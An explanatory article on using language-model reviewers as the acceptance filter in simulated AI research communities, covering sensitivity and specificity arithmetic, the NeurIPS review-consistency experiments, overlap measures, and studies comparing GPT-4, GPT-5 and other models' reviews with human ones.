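# Language-model peer review as a filter in simulated research communities

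## What does a language-model reviewer do, and what would make it a good filter?

In peer review, researchers in a field judge a piece of research, usually before a journal or conference publishes it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write both research papers and reviews in the usual form, with a summary, strengths and weaknesses, scores and a recommendation. In a simulated research community, some language-model systems, called author agents, write papers, and others, called model reviewers, assess them. Papers that pass enter a shared record that later papers build on. The community's filter is the rule for deciding, based on the reviews, which papers enter the record.

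Parts of a simulated research community already exist. The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI and several universities, takes a machine-learning project from idea to finished manuscript and includes an automated reviewer. In UBC Computer Science's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), Jeff Clune, one of the project's lead authors, proposes using it to create "entire scientific communities of AI agents" whose discoveries build on earlier ones. If the reviewer in such a community accepts bad papers, later papers build on them.

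### The jobs of peer review

Human peer review serves many purposes. In *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues mention checking that conclusions follow from evidence, judging originality, catching statistical mistakes and fabricated data, and engaging constructively with authors. Publication decisions also influence hiring, promotion and grants. Apart from these effects on careers, most of the purposes amount to selecting papers, finding errors and advising authors.

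A reviewer can be good at one of these jobs and bad at another. A reviewer who finds a mistake in a proof helps the author even if the mistake doesn't change the verdict, and a reviewer whose advice improves every paper may still be unable to tell which of two papers is better.

A reviewer's most important job in a simulated research community is selecting papers, because selection always determines what later author agents will read. Advice matters only if the author agent acts on it, and finding an error protects the record only if it changes the verdict or the text. Human fields have a second check, since readers ignore weak papers and other laboratories fail to reproduce false results. A community made entirely of language models may have nobody outside it to do this. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation*, treat judging research as a separate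 role for language models, the "Evaluator", which assesses the rigour, novelty and significance of what other systems produce. A model that is good at producing research is not necessarily good at evaluating it.

### From manuscript to verdict

A model review starts with the manuscript as text. *ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) converts each paper to Markdown, a plain-text format. The Automated Reviewer in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) works from the PDF. The model cannot judge anything lost in conversion, such as a figure.

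The prompt is the set of written instructions that accompanies the manuscript. It gives the model a role and specifies what to look for, and designers usually paste in the guidelines of a real conference. ReviewerToo uses those of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), and the Automated Reviewer uses those of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), both leading machine-learning conferences. ReviewerToo can also add a summary of related literature, compiled by a separate search agent, and a persona such as "theorist" or "empiricist". In the ReviewerToo tests, a "permissive" persona accepted too many papers and a "critical" one strongly favoured rejection, so the filter's severity depends in good part on a few sentences of instructions.

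The model then writes the review, which contains a summary, strengths, weaknesses, and remarks on qualities such as novelty, soundness and presentation. ReviewerToo requires each judgement to cite a passage in the manuscript or an item in the literature summary, and it reruns the reviewer if that support is missing.

The reviewer gives scores after its written comments. On the form that NeurIPS gave its human reviewers in 2021, the overall rating runs from 1 ("trivial or wrong") to 10 (top 5% of accepted papers), with the acceptance threshold between 5 and 6. Model reviewers often fill in a similar form, with further scores for soundness, contribution or the reviewer's confidence. ReviewerToo uses categories instead, from desk rejection up to a conference talk. In either case, the model generates the rating as more text, and the procedure doesn't guarantee that a review listing serious weaknesses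 will also give a low rating.

An acceptance rule turns several such reviews into a decision. *The AI Scientist* (2024), the first paper on that system, combined five reviews of each manuscript and set the acceptance threshold at a score of 6. Other designs take a majority vote or give the reviews to another model acting as area chair, the person at a human conference who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. The same reviews can lead to different decisions under different rules. Raising the threshold or requiring unanimity keeps out more bad papers, but also more good ones.

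The underlying model matters as much as the rule. *GUIDE* (2025) ran the AI Scientist's reviewer on ICLR 2025 papers using several models. The reviewer accepted 17.1% of the papers with GPT-4.1-nano, 69.2% with QwQ-32B and 85.4% with DeepSeek-R1, while the conference itself had accepted 31.7%. With GPT-4o-mini, it tended to reject everything. These are older models, so the figures are little guide to how a current one would behave, but they show that a recommendation to accept has no fixed meaning until someone has calibrated it for the model in question. A community could avoid this problem by admitting a fixed share of the highest-scoring papers in each round, though it would then admit bad work whenever a round had too few good papers.

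### The basic loop

The simulated community runs in rounds. Each round starts with a shared record, which may at first be only a handful of seed papers. Author agents read some of the record, choose questions and write new papers. Model reviewers score these papers, and the filter admits some of them to the record. In the next round, the author agents read the enlarged record, cite and extend the admitted papers, and take their results as given.

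Many designs add a smaller loop inside each round, in which an author agent receives its reviews, revises, and resubmits. *AppliedScientist* (2026), a study of repeated revision under model review, points out that the reviewer in such a loop both measures the paper and guides the next revision, so a better author agent does not help if the reviewer keeps rewarding the wrong changes. Scores may rise because the papers improve or because they suit the reviewer better. To help separate these explanations, the study includes a condition in which the author agent revises from a fixed self-review prompt and never sees the reviews, which are used only for measurement.

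### How much of the accepted work is good?

Suppose every paper is either good or bad and someone knows which. Two numbers then describe a filter. Its *sensitivity* is the share of good papers it accepts, and its *specificity* is the share of bad papers it rejects. Some studies instead report the complements, which are the false-negative rate (the share of good papers rejected) and the false-positive rate (the share of bad papers accepted). *Balanced accuracy* is the average of sensitivity and specificity. It is useful because plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can be high even for a reviewer that can't tell good papers from bad. If only one paper in ten is good, a reviewer that rejects everything has an accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as the expected score from flipping a coin.

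These numbers alone don't determine the quality of the record, which also depends on how many of the submissions were good. Suppose 100 of 1,000 submitted papers are good, and a reviewer is right 70% of the time on good and bad papers alike. It accepts 70 of the good papers and 30% of the 900 bad ones, which is 270, so only about 21% of the 340 accepted papers are good. If half of the 1,000 papers were good, the same reviewer would accept 350 good papers and 150 bad ones, and 70% of the record would be good.

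In general, if *p* is the share of good papers among the submissions, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, then the share of good papers among those accepted is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)).

When *p* is small, the second term in the denominator dominates, and that term depends on specificity. The table shows the two cases above and two possible improvements to the reviewer.

| Good papers in 1,000 | Sensitivity | Specificity | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Good share of accepted |
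|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% | 70% | 70 | 270 | 21% |
| 500 | 70% | 70% | 350 | 150 | 70% |
| 100 | 90% | 70% | 90 | 270 | 25% |
| 100 | 70% | 90% | 70 | 90 | 44% |

The last two rows have the same balanced accuracy, 80%, but they describe very different filters. When good papers are rare, accepting more of them improves the record slightly, while rejecting more of the bad ones roughly doubles the share of accepted papers that are good. Designers should plan for this case, because author agents can produce papers in bulk with little effort. The stricter reviewer in the last row still rejects 30 of every 100 good papers, and if those are the unusual ones, the community may never recover them.

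Another common measure is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, where precision is the share of accepted papers that are good. *GUIDE* tested a reviewer built on DeepSeek-R1 and found an F1 of 49.5%, slightly above the 48.4% it gives for human reviewers, although the model's accuracy was 40.7% against 73.4% for humans. The model's F1 was this high because it accepted papers readily. In a pool where 31.7% of papers deserve acceptance, a reviewer that accepted every paper would have an F1 of about 48%, so matching the human F1 score is weak evidence that a reviewer works as a filter.

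### The human baseline

The best-known evidence on how well human reviewers do comes from testing whether two groups of them reach the same decision on the same submissions, because there is no definitive list of good papers to check their decisions against. NeurIPS has run this experiment twice.

Cortes and Lawrence, the program chairs of NeurIPS 2014, report their experiment in full in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They had two committees independently judge about 10% of the 1,678 submissions. They assigned reviewers to the committees at random but divided the area chairs by hand so that both committees covered the needed expertise. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 25.9%.

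The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). They randomly chose 10% of submissions, recruited two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers for each, and randomly split these people between two copies of the paper. Neither committee knew that a second copy existed. The two committees made conflicting recommendations on 203 of 882 papers (23.0%).

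The committees accepted 22.7% of the papers on average, and two committees accepting at random at that rate would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, of them. The real committees disagreed on 23%, about a third less. Most of their agreement was on rejections. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that, of the papers one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%, so a rerun of the conference would have replaced about half of its programme. The 2014 figure was almost the same.

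Some of the disagreement is less alarming because it concerned borderline papers. When the organisers showed area chairs and their seniors the other committee's reviews, 48% of the responses called the paper borderline, with no real dispute. Only 7% said the other committee had been right. But some conflicts arose because one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or close prior work. Disagreement also grew with selectivity. If NeurIPS had accepted only the papers that one committee picked for talks or spotlights, about 3% of the total, the other committee would have left out 88.8% of them, which is barely better than chance. A community that wants to keep only its very best papers would therefore need the kind of judgement these committees agreed on least.

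Developers also compare automated reviewers with the human figures from the 2021 results. Yamada and colleagues list error rates that, if one committee's decisions are treated as the truth, give the other a sensitivity of 48% and a specificity of 83%, and they put its balanced accuracy at 66%. The accompanying plain accuracy is 73%, rather than the 77% implied by a disagreement rate of 23%, because the organisers counted 118 papers withdrawn after their authors saw the first reviews as agreement. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764, or 26.6%. *The Review Lottery* (2026), which estimates the noise in ICLR reviews from 2017 to 2025, still checks its method against the two experiments.

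### Agreement with people and being right

Most tests of model reviewers treat the conference's decision as the correct answer. Sahu and colleagues do so explicitly, counting a verdict as an error if it differs from ICLR 2025's. This is practical because thousands of such decisions are public, but agreement with them is an imperfect measure of whether a reviewer is right.

Committee decisions are a noisy standard for scoring a reviewer. Suppose that each committee judges a paper correctly with probability *a*, the same for good and bad papers, and that the two committees' mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so *a*² + (1 − *a*)² = 0.77, which gives *a* ≈ 0.87. Under those assumptions, a flawless reviewer scored against a committee's decisions would be marked wrong on about 13% of papers. Committees probably make mistakes on the same difficult papers,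 in which case 77% agreement would imply a higher error rate.

Part of the noise in review scores comes from differences in reviewers' tastes. Cortes and Lawrence modelled each score from 2014 as the sum of a quality that all reviewers see, the reviewer's general tendency to score high or low, and the reviewer's individual opinion of the paper. With the general tendency removed, shared quality and individual opinion each accounted for about half of the variation. They also followed the papers for seven years and found no significant correlation between scores and later citations among the 414 accepted papers (0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22, and one of these papers had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. The evidence for the first claim is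 a weak correlation. The evidence for the second is also limited, because accepted papers all score near the top of the scale, which weakens any correlation, and because citations measure influence better than truth. Still, a model trained to reproduce such scores would learn a good deal that has little to do with merit.

Human reviewers also miss mistakes. Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment in which researchers planted eight weaknesses of design or analysis in a manuscript. Reviewers found two of them on average, and 16% found none. If human reviewers overlook a fatal flaw and accept a paper, a model reviewer that catches the flaw and rejects the paper is marked wrong. The human decisions used as the answer key also concern papers that people wrote for a venue with limited room, whereas a filter in a simulated community has to judge papers written by author agents, which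 may have different kinds of faults.

A reviewer can be consistent without being a good filter. *APRES* (2026) compared committees of language models with the two NeurIPS results and found that the models could be significantly more consistent than people. Cortes and Lawrence had already pointed out that two committees that accepted papers according to the number of references would agree perfectly and be useless. They also argued that if a process must make errors, it may be better for the errors to vary, so that no type of paper is rejected every time. A human author whose paper is misjudged by one committee can submit it to another. In a simulated community with one model as its only reviewer, a prejudice against some kind of argument would affect every paper of that kind in every round, and the agreement between repeated reviews would look like reliability.

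Better tests examine the content of a review rather than its verdict. One way is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewer finds, which allows at least one of the reviewer's jobs to be scored against known answers. Another is to compare the criticisms that different reviewers make. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) reanalyzes 298 papers from the 2021 experiment. It uses a language model to split their 2,319 reviews into individual claims, then examines how far the two committees raised the same issues and whether their criticisms were correct.

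## Do model reviewers raise the same problems as human reviewers?

Researchers compare model reviews with human ones much as the reanalysis of the 2021 NeurIPS experiment compared what two committees wrote about the same papers. They measure *overlap*, the share of the criticisms in one review that another review of the same paper also makes. The measure is popular because it can be used on any paper that already has human reviews, without an answer key.

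### Measuring overlap

Researchers first split each review into separate criticisms and then decide which criticisms in one review match those in the other. They usually give both jobs to a language model, since a study may involve thousands of reviews. If *A* is the set of criticisms in one review and *B* the set in the other, the overlap is

|*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A*|,

the number of criticisms in *A* that have a match in *B*, divided by the number in *A*. The result depends on which review is *A*. If it is the model's, the formula gives the share of the model's criticisms that the human also made. If it is the human's, the formula gives the share of the human's criticisms that the model found. A model that makes one safe criticism can do very well on the first measure and badly on the second, while a model that makes fifty can do the opposite.

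Suppose a human reviewer complains that a paper's experiments use only one dataset and omit the standard baseline, and that the proof of its main theorem assumes the errors are independent when they are not. A model reviewer of the same paper also objects to the single dataset and missing baseline, and to the lack of running times and error bars. It says the theorem's assumptions need more discussion.

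Each review contains two criticisms under coarse splitting, one about the experiments and one about the theorem. Under fine splitting, the human review contains three and the model's contains five. The theorem criticisms match under a loose rule because both concern the assumptions, but not under a strict rule, because the model's review does not identify the false assumption. The table shows the share of the model's criticisms that the human also made.

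| Splitting | Loose matching | Strict matching |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 2 of 2 (100%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Fine | 3 of 5 (60%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

The same two reviews can therefore have an overlap of 40% or 100%, depending on how their criticisms are split and matched. With fine splitting and strict matching, the model raises 2 of the 3 human criticisms, or 67%. The one it misses is serious enough to reject the paper, but the overlap measure counts it the same as the criticism about the missing dataset.

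Researchers put pairs of human reviews through the same matching procedure and use the result as a baseline. The baseline is imperfect because model reviews differ from human ones in length and construction, and the procedure may treat them differently. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) compared only weaknesses, because one broad statement of praise from a model had matched six separate strengths listed by human reviewers. It also tested three ways of matching the same criticisms. The average overlap was 37% with a language model that could consult the paper, 36% with a cheaper method that compares numerical representations of sentence meaning, and 13% with a count of shared words. Even the first two methods often matched different criticisms, so the averages are more reliable than the results for a single paper.

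### GPT-4 in 2023

The first large comparison used GPT-4, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. In *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had it review 3,096 accepted papers from 15 journals of the *Nature* family and 1,709 ICLR submissions, both accepted and rejected. GPT-4 also split the reviews into separate comments and matched them. It rated the similarity of each match, and the researchers kept only pairs rated "strongly related" or higher because lower ratings were often inconsistent with human judgement. They checked the matching against human labels for 12,035 pairs of comments. About 78% of GPT-4's matches were right, and it found about 88% of the true matches.

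To make the comparison fair, the study cut the first review in each pair of human reviews to the number of comments GPT-4 had made on the same paper.

| Papers | GPT-4's comments that a given human also made | One human's comments that another also made |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* family | 30.85% | 28.58% |
| ICLR, all | 39.23% | 35.25% |
| ICLR, accepted for a talk | 30.63% | 23.54% |
| ICLR, rejected | 47.09% | 43.80% |

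By this measure, GPT-4 agreed with a human reviewer slightly more than another human did. Both GPT-4 and the other human agreed with the reviewer most on rejected papers. Liang and colleagues suggest this is because such papers have more obvious flaws.

GPT-4 missed most of the problems that human reviewers raised, even those on which several reviewers agreed. It repeated only 11% of the criticisms that a single reviewer of a *Nature*-family paper had raised and 32% of those that at least three reviewers shared. For ICLR papers, the share of such shared criticisms it repeated was 39%. But GPT-4 was handicapped because it could not see figures and read only the first 6,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each paper, about half of an average *Nature*-family article. The *Nature*-family articles were also the published versions, in which authors had presumably already dealt with many of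 the reviewers' complaints.

Liang and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 wrote the same review for every paper by comparing the human reviews of one paper with GPT-4's review of another. For *Nature*-family papers, the second paper came from the same journal and broad subject area. Overlap fell from 30.85% to 0.43% for *Nature*-family papers and from 39.23% to 3.91% for ICLR papers. Comments that would fit any paper therefore account for at most about a tenth of the measured overlap at ICLR. The test is worse at detecting formulaic criticism that fills in details from the paper. For example, a reviewer who had read only the abstract could ask for a named method to be tested on more than a named dataset, and that request would match little in a review of some other paper.

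In a sample of ICLR comments, GPT-4 was about twice as likely as humans to ask for experiments on more datasets. Humans were almost seven times as likely to ask for ablations (experiments that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes) and more than ten times as likely to comment on novelty. In a simulated research community, a reviewer that rarely considers novelty would let the record fill with restatements of earlier papers.

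The researchers also asked 308 people at 110 US institutions to judge GPT-4's feedback on their own papers. Of these, 57.4% found it helpful or very helpful, and 82.4% found it more beneficial than the feedback of at least some human reviewers. But that 82.4% includes 41.9% who thought it less helpful than many human reviews and 20.1% who thought it about as helpful. Only 20.4% rated it above human feedback. The participants had volunteered, so they may have been unusually keen on such tools. Several complained that the reviews did not examine the design of their methods in any depth. The survey supports using a model to advise authors, but it gives little reason to trust one to select papers.

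### GPT-5 and the length of reviews

Fichtl and colleagues repeated this kind of comparison in August 2026 with GPT-5 and two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL-235B. They used 50 submissions to ICLR 2026 and 31 papers accepted by *Nature Communications*, all in the versions the human reviewers had seen. A model that reads a revised paper can't find problems the authors have already fixed, and the comparison would wrongly count those as misses.

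They also measured overlap in the other direction by pooling all the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised about a paper and calculating the share that a given review recovered. These figures are therefore not comparable with those in the table above. GPT-5 recovered 52% of the pooled weaknesses at ICLR and 33% at *Nature Communications*. A single human review, held out and compared with the others, recovered 27% and 14%, respectively.

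Much of GPT-5's advantage comes from writing more. Its ICLR reviews averaged 3,447 words, against 454 for human reviews, and its median review contained 36 separate points, against 11. To correct for this, the researchers took the average number of weaknesses that human reviewers raised about each paper, then averaged the model's coverage over every possible selection of that many weaknesses from its review. Most of the gap disappeared. All three models and the humans fell within a narrow range, and GPT-5 was close to the human baseline, meaning that a weakness picked at random from its review was about as likely to match a human criticism as one picked from another human's review. The correction may be somewhat unfair to GPT-5, since a reviewer told to keep only its best points would presumably not choose them at random.

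An author can ignore the wrong points in a long review, but a filter has to produce a verdict, so if every paper receives dozens of points, someone or something must decide which of them matter. Fichtl and colleagues offer some encouraging evidence that GPT-5 recovers serious criticisms more often than minor ones. They had another model label each human criticism as essential, recommended or minor, and GPT-5 recovered 46% of the essential ones, 34% of the recommended ones and 12% of the minor ones. Llama recovered 22% of the essential criticisms and Qwen 26%. However, the labelling model saw only the review, so "essential" describes how serious the reviewer made the problem sound. The researchers also give no human figures by seriousness, so it's unclear whether 46% is better than a human reviewer would manage with as many words.

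The three models differed far more in how they wrote. On a measure of detail, where lower scores mean more detailed text, GPT-5's ICLR reviews scored 60.7, human reviews 68.4, and Llama's and Qwen's about 70. GPT-5 also referred to numbered figures, tables, sections and equations about 113 times per review, compared with 1.3 times in human reviews and 0.4 in Llama's. After adjusting for length, GPT-5 still did this about eleven times as often as people. The researchers had told all three models to cite such evidence, so the count partly reflects how closely each model followed that instruction. A reviewer can also cite a table and misread it, but the references make criticisms easier for an author or another model to check.

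Llama relied on stock complaints. The researchers searched for phrases that suit almost any machine-learning paper, such as requests for a "more comprehensive analysis" or for tests on "real-world datasets". Each phrase appeared in 9 to 37 of Llama's 50 ICLR reviews, at most 8 of GPT-5's, and at most 14 of the 192 human reviews.

### Different papers, similar criticism

For selection, it matters whether a reviewer criticises bad papers more than good ones. In *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared five models with human reviewers on 1,683 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS. They chose papers on which the human reviewers largely agreed, taking good, borderline and weak papers from the top, middle and bottom of the score range. They then used software to count scientific terms, such as the names of tasks, methods and metrics,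 in each section of a review. The average counts for ICLR 2025 were as follows:

| Section and reviewer | Good papers | Borderline papers | Weak papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses, human | 9.12 | 11.20 | 13.68 |
| Weaknesses, GPT-4o | 3.70 | 3.87 | 3.91 |
| Strengths, human | 6.04 | 4.46 | 3.47 |
| Strengths, GPT-4o | 6.99 | 7.29 | 7.28 |

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, used 59% fewer terms than human reviewers to criticize good papers and 71% fewer to criticize weak ones. Human reviewers used 50% more terms to criticize weak papers than good ones, while GPT-4o used 5.7% more. Li and colleagues report similar trends for the other four models.

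These counts of terms are only a rough guide to the number or importance of criticisms. A reviewer who points out that a proof is circular may use hardly any technical terms, while one who asks for six more baselines will use many. The shortage of criticism also seems to depend on the model and the prompt, since GPT-5's reviews were far longer and more detailed a year later. The lack of variation is more worrying for a filter. If a review of one of the worst papers contains about as much praise and criticism as a review of one of the best, an area chair, human or model, who reads only the reviews has little basis for telling the papers apart. Whether newer models' scores still have this fault is a separate question, which depends on how generous the scores are.

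### What the criticisms are about

Two reviewers can object to the same experiment for different reasons. In *Beyond Human-Likeness*, Yang, Thelwall and He (2026) therefore classified criticisms by their function in a review. They used the human reviews of 11,560 submissions to ICLR 2025 and had Gemma3-27B, a fairly small open model, review each paper.

Criticisms of a paper's ideas, its contribution or the authors' awareness of its limits made up 45.1% of the weaknesses identified in human reviews and 37.9% in Gemma's, which focused more on procedure. Gemma more often gave explicit reasons for its criticisms. On a scale where 1 is a bare claim and 5 includes an answer to a counterargument, Gemma averaged 1.75 and humans 1.58. Gemma's questions were more often about how parts of a study fitted together, whereas human questions more often suggested a particular revision.

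The researchers then gave Gemma a prompt that stressed what expert reviewers care about, including the importance of the problem and whether the evidence supported the claims. On a sample of 600 papers, Gemma's argument score rose from 1.77 to 2.96, far above the human 1.58. Its share of higher-level criticism rose only from 37.7% to 40.6%, still short of the human 44.6%, and its questions guided revision less often than before. The prompt made the reviews look more expert but did little to bring their priorities closer to those of human reviewers. Telling a model to act like a senior researcher may therefore do little to improve a filter, though a stronger model might respond differently.

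Gemma also classified the criticisms, and its labels agreed only moderately with human judgments in a check of 300 of them. Qwen3-32B's labels agreed better with the human judgments, and most of the main differences kept their direction when the researchers swapped the models that wrote and labelled the reviews. Gemma read the version of each paper that was online when the researchers collected it, which may already have been revised in response to the human reviews. The overall pattern is therefore more reliable than the exact size of a seven-point gap.

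*PeerCheck* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' result. It found that reviews by GPT-4o, Claude-3.7-Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 emphasised theory, while human reviews emphasised methodology and experiments. But *PeerCheck* looked at the terms used in reviews, whereas Yang and colleagues classified whole criticisms, and a review can use many theoretical terms without questioning the paper's main idea. The two studies also tested different models. GPT-5 showed yet another pattern, with new experiments making up 31% of its recommendations to authors, against 21% of those from humans, who more often asked for clarification. Model reviewers may therefore not all neglect the same topics.

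There is less evidence outside machine learning. In the *Postgraduate Medical Journal*, Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok conclude that AI can screen papers for basic errors but lacks insight, critical judgement and awareness of context. Their conclusion fits the 2023 complaints about shallow criticism of methods better than GPT-5's record on the criticisms labelled essential.

### Does high overlap mean a good reviewer?

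Overlap with human reviewers is somewhat related to competence. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which includes the GPT-4 analysis, also gives results for Llama 2 and Falcon, two weaker models of the same period, and both overlapped much less than GPT-4 did. When papers have well-known kinds of faults, a reviewer whose criticisms almost never match anyone else's is probably not reading the papers well.

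Above that level, the measure stops being informative. In the August 2026 comparison, Llama 4 Scout came close to GPT-5 after the researchers corrected for length, even though it cited almost nothing in the manuscripts and repeated stock complaints. Stock complaints can match human reviews because human reviewers make them too. If half of all human reviews in a field ask for more datasets, a reviewer that always asks for them will often agree with a human one. The figures for rejected papers also suggest that overlap is highest where problems are easiest to see, so a high average may come mostly from flaws that any reviewer would catch.

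Low overlap is just as hard to interpret. On *Nature*-family papers, 42% of GPT-4's comments matched nothing that a human reviewer had raised. Some of these may have been mistakes or trivia, but in the 2023 survey 65.3% of researchers thought the model's feedback offered, at least to some extent, points that human reviewers had overlooked or underemphasised. One author already knew about limitations that the model raised and the reviewers had missed. Human reviewers also mostly raise different points from each other, and an editor who picks a statistician and a biologist to review the same paper would want them to notice different things.

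A model can therefore match the human level of overlap and still be a much worse reviewer than a human, or a better one. If 30% of a human's criticisms and 30% of a model's match those of a second human, the comparison doesn't measure the quality of the other 70%. The model's remaining criticisms could be padding where the human's draw on years of work on the topic, or they could include an error the model found by checking a calculation that nobody else had time for. When only one of the NeurIPS committees noticed an incorrect proof, that criticism didn't count as overlap, but it was more useful to the filter than shared requests for experiments. Someone who knows the field has to check an unmatched criticism against the paper to tell whether the flaw is real or invented.

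## Are the criticisms correct, important and complete?

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 specialists from the physical, biological and health sciences judge 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The specialists spent 469 hours judging the criticisms one at a time, including those that no other reviewer had made.

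The human criticisms came from the journals' published first-round reviews. The model reviewers were GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic and Gemini 3.0 Pro from Google. They read the same pre-review manuscripts as the human reviewers and could open supplementary files, inspect source code and search the web, except the publisher's sites, which the researchers blocked. Each model could make at most five criticisms per paper and had to support them with quotations.

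A scientist from the paper's subfield first decided whether each criticism was correct, meaning that the problem existed and the reviewer had stated it clearly. The scientist then scored the significance of each correct criticism, giving 2 if fixing the problem would meaningfully improve the paper, 1 for matters such as typos, and 0 if the review would be better without the point. If a criticism scored 1 or 2, the scientist also decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. The last column of the table shows the share of criticisms that were correct, scored 2 and had enough evidence. The scientists also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

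| Reviewer | Correct | Mean significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The models were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms tended to matter more. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2's lead over the best human was statistically significant, while Claude's and Gemini's leads could easily be due to chance. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2's to be at least as good as the best human review in 48.6% of cases, compared with just under a third for each of the other two models.

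The limit of five criticisms may have helped the models, although Kim and colleagues regard it as a stricter standard for them. Human reviews contained 8.8 criticisms on average. A reviewer who makes nine points probably includes some minor ones, which lower the average significance, while a model restricted to five can leave them out. The instruction to supply quotations may also explain some of the models' lead on evidence.

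A second scientist also judged the criticisms of 27 of the papers. The two scientists agreed about correctness 85.8% of the time, but chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement because both accepted most criticisms. They agreed about significance 59.9% of the time. The study is therefore better evidence about averages than about which particular criticisms were wrong.

The scientists' judgments help assess criticisms that can't be checked by overlap with human reviews. About a quarter of the models' criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews. The scientists judged 81.8% of these correct, close to the 84.4% for criticisms that did match, though the unmatched ones were somewhat less likely to be highly significant.

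The models also missed many good criticisms, partly because of the limit on length. A single model raised 36.3% of the human criticisms that had passed all three tests, and the three models together raised 59.2%. In a follow-up benchmark, GPT-5.4 raised 26.6% of the best human criticisms when allowed five points and 42.3% when allowed fifteen. That benchmark uses a language model instead of the scientists to judge the criticisms, and this judge seems much more lenient. It passed 88.9% of GPT-5.2's criticisms, while the scientists passed 60.0%.

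### What the models got wrong

The scientists also wrote comments, which Kim and colleagues sorted into 16 kinds of weakness and 6 kinds of strength. The most common complaint, made in 54 of the 260 comments on weaknesses, was that a model lacked knowledge of a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2's review objected that a particle-physics paper gave too little detail about its simulations and fitted parameters for outsiders to reproduce the result. The scientist agreed that the details were missing but called the objection irrelevant, because CERN keeps such material internally and doesn't expect authors to publish it. In another 46 comments, the scientists complained of demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope.

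In 37 comments, scientists pointed out that a model had said something was missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of future air pollution in China for ignoring a known bias in climate models, although the study described a calibration procedure, with an equation, to deal with that bias. Kim and colleagues attribute such mistakes to how the models handle long material. A model working through many files eventually has to summarise what it has read, and it can lose details. Scientists also commonly complained that the three models repeated each other and that their reviews were vague or wordy.

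Scientists mostly praised the models for laborious checking, commending them 45 times for statistical and methodological rigour and 28 times for inspecting source code. In a paper on neural networks for quantum physics, GPT-5.2 noticed that the main formula and the written algorithm seemed to describe different calculations, and it used the code to show why the difference mattered. The scientist who judged this criticism admitted that they don't regularly check code because it takes too long.

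A filter's mistakes about a field's norms may be harder to correct than its misreadings of a paper. A second model could find the overlooked calibration procedure by searching the manuscript. But a similar search to check the particle-physics objection would confirm that the details were missing, and the paper might be rejected for following normal practice. The study can't show how often this would happen to papers of different quality, because leading journals eventually published all 82 papers in it.

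### A model review for every paper at AAAI-26

In a trial at AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled model review alongside at least two human ones (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The model reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewer.

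The system received each paper both as a PDF and as plain text. It examined the paper in five stages:

- **Story:** the problem and how the paper presents it
- **Presentation:** the clarity of the paper
- **Evaluations:** whether the tests were sufficient, with a tool for running code
- **Correctness:** the mathematics and algorithms, with the same tool
- **Significance:** the paper's place in the existing literature, with web search

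The system then combined its findings into a draft, checked the draft for unsupported claims and inconsistencies with the paper, and revised it. Another automated check flagged possible problems for a person to inspect. The whole run took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. OpenAI, a sponsor of the conference, supplied the API credits (prepaid use of its models) to develop, run and evaluate the system.

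Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses, 2,009 about model reviews and the rest about human ones. They rated their agreement with statements about a review on a scale from −2 to 2. Model reviews scored higher than human ones on six of the nine measures of quality, with the largest advantages in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61). But respondents thought model reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38), contain technical errors of their own (0.22) and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

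Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the model reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Participation was voluntary and the model reviews were labelled as such, so enthusiasm for AI or hostility to it could have affected the ratings. Authors were more favourable than committee members, perhaps because authors mainly want help with a paper, while committee members have to decide whether to accept it.
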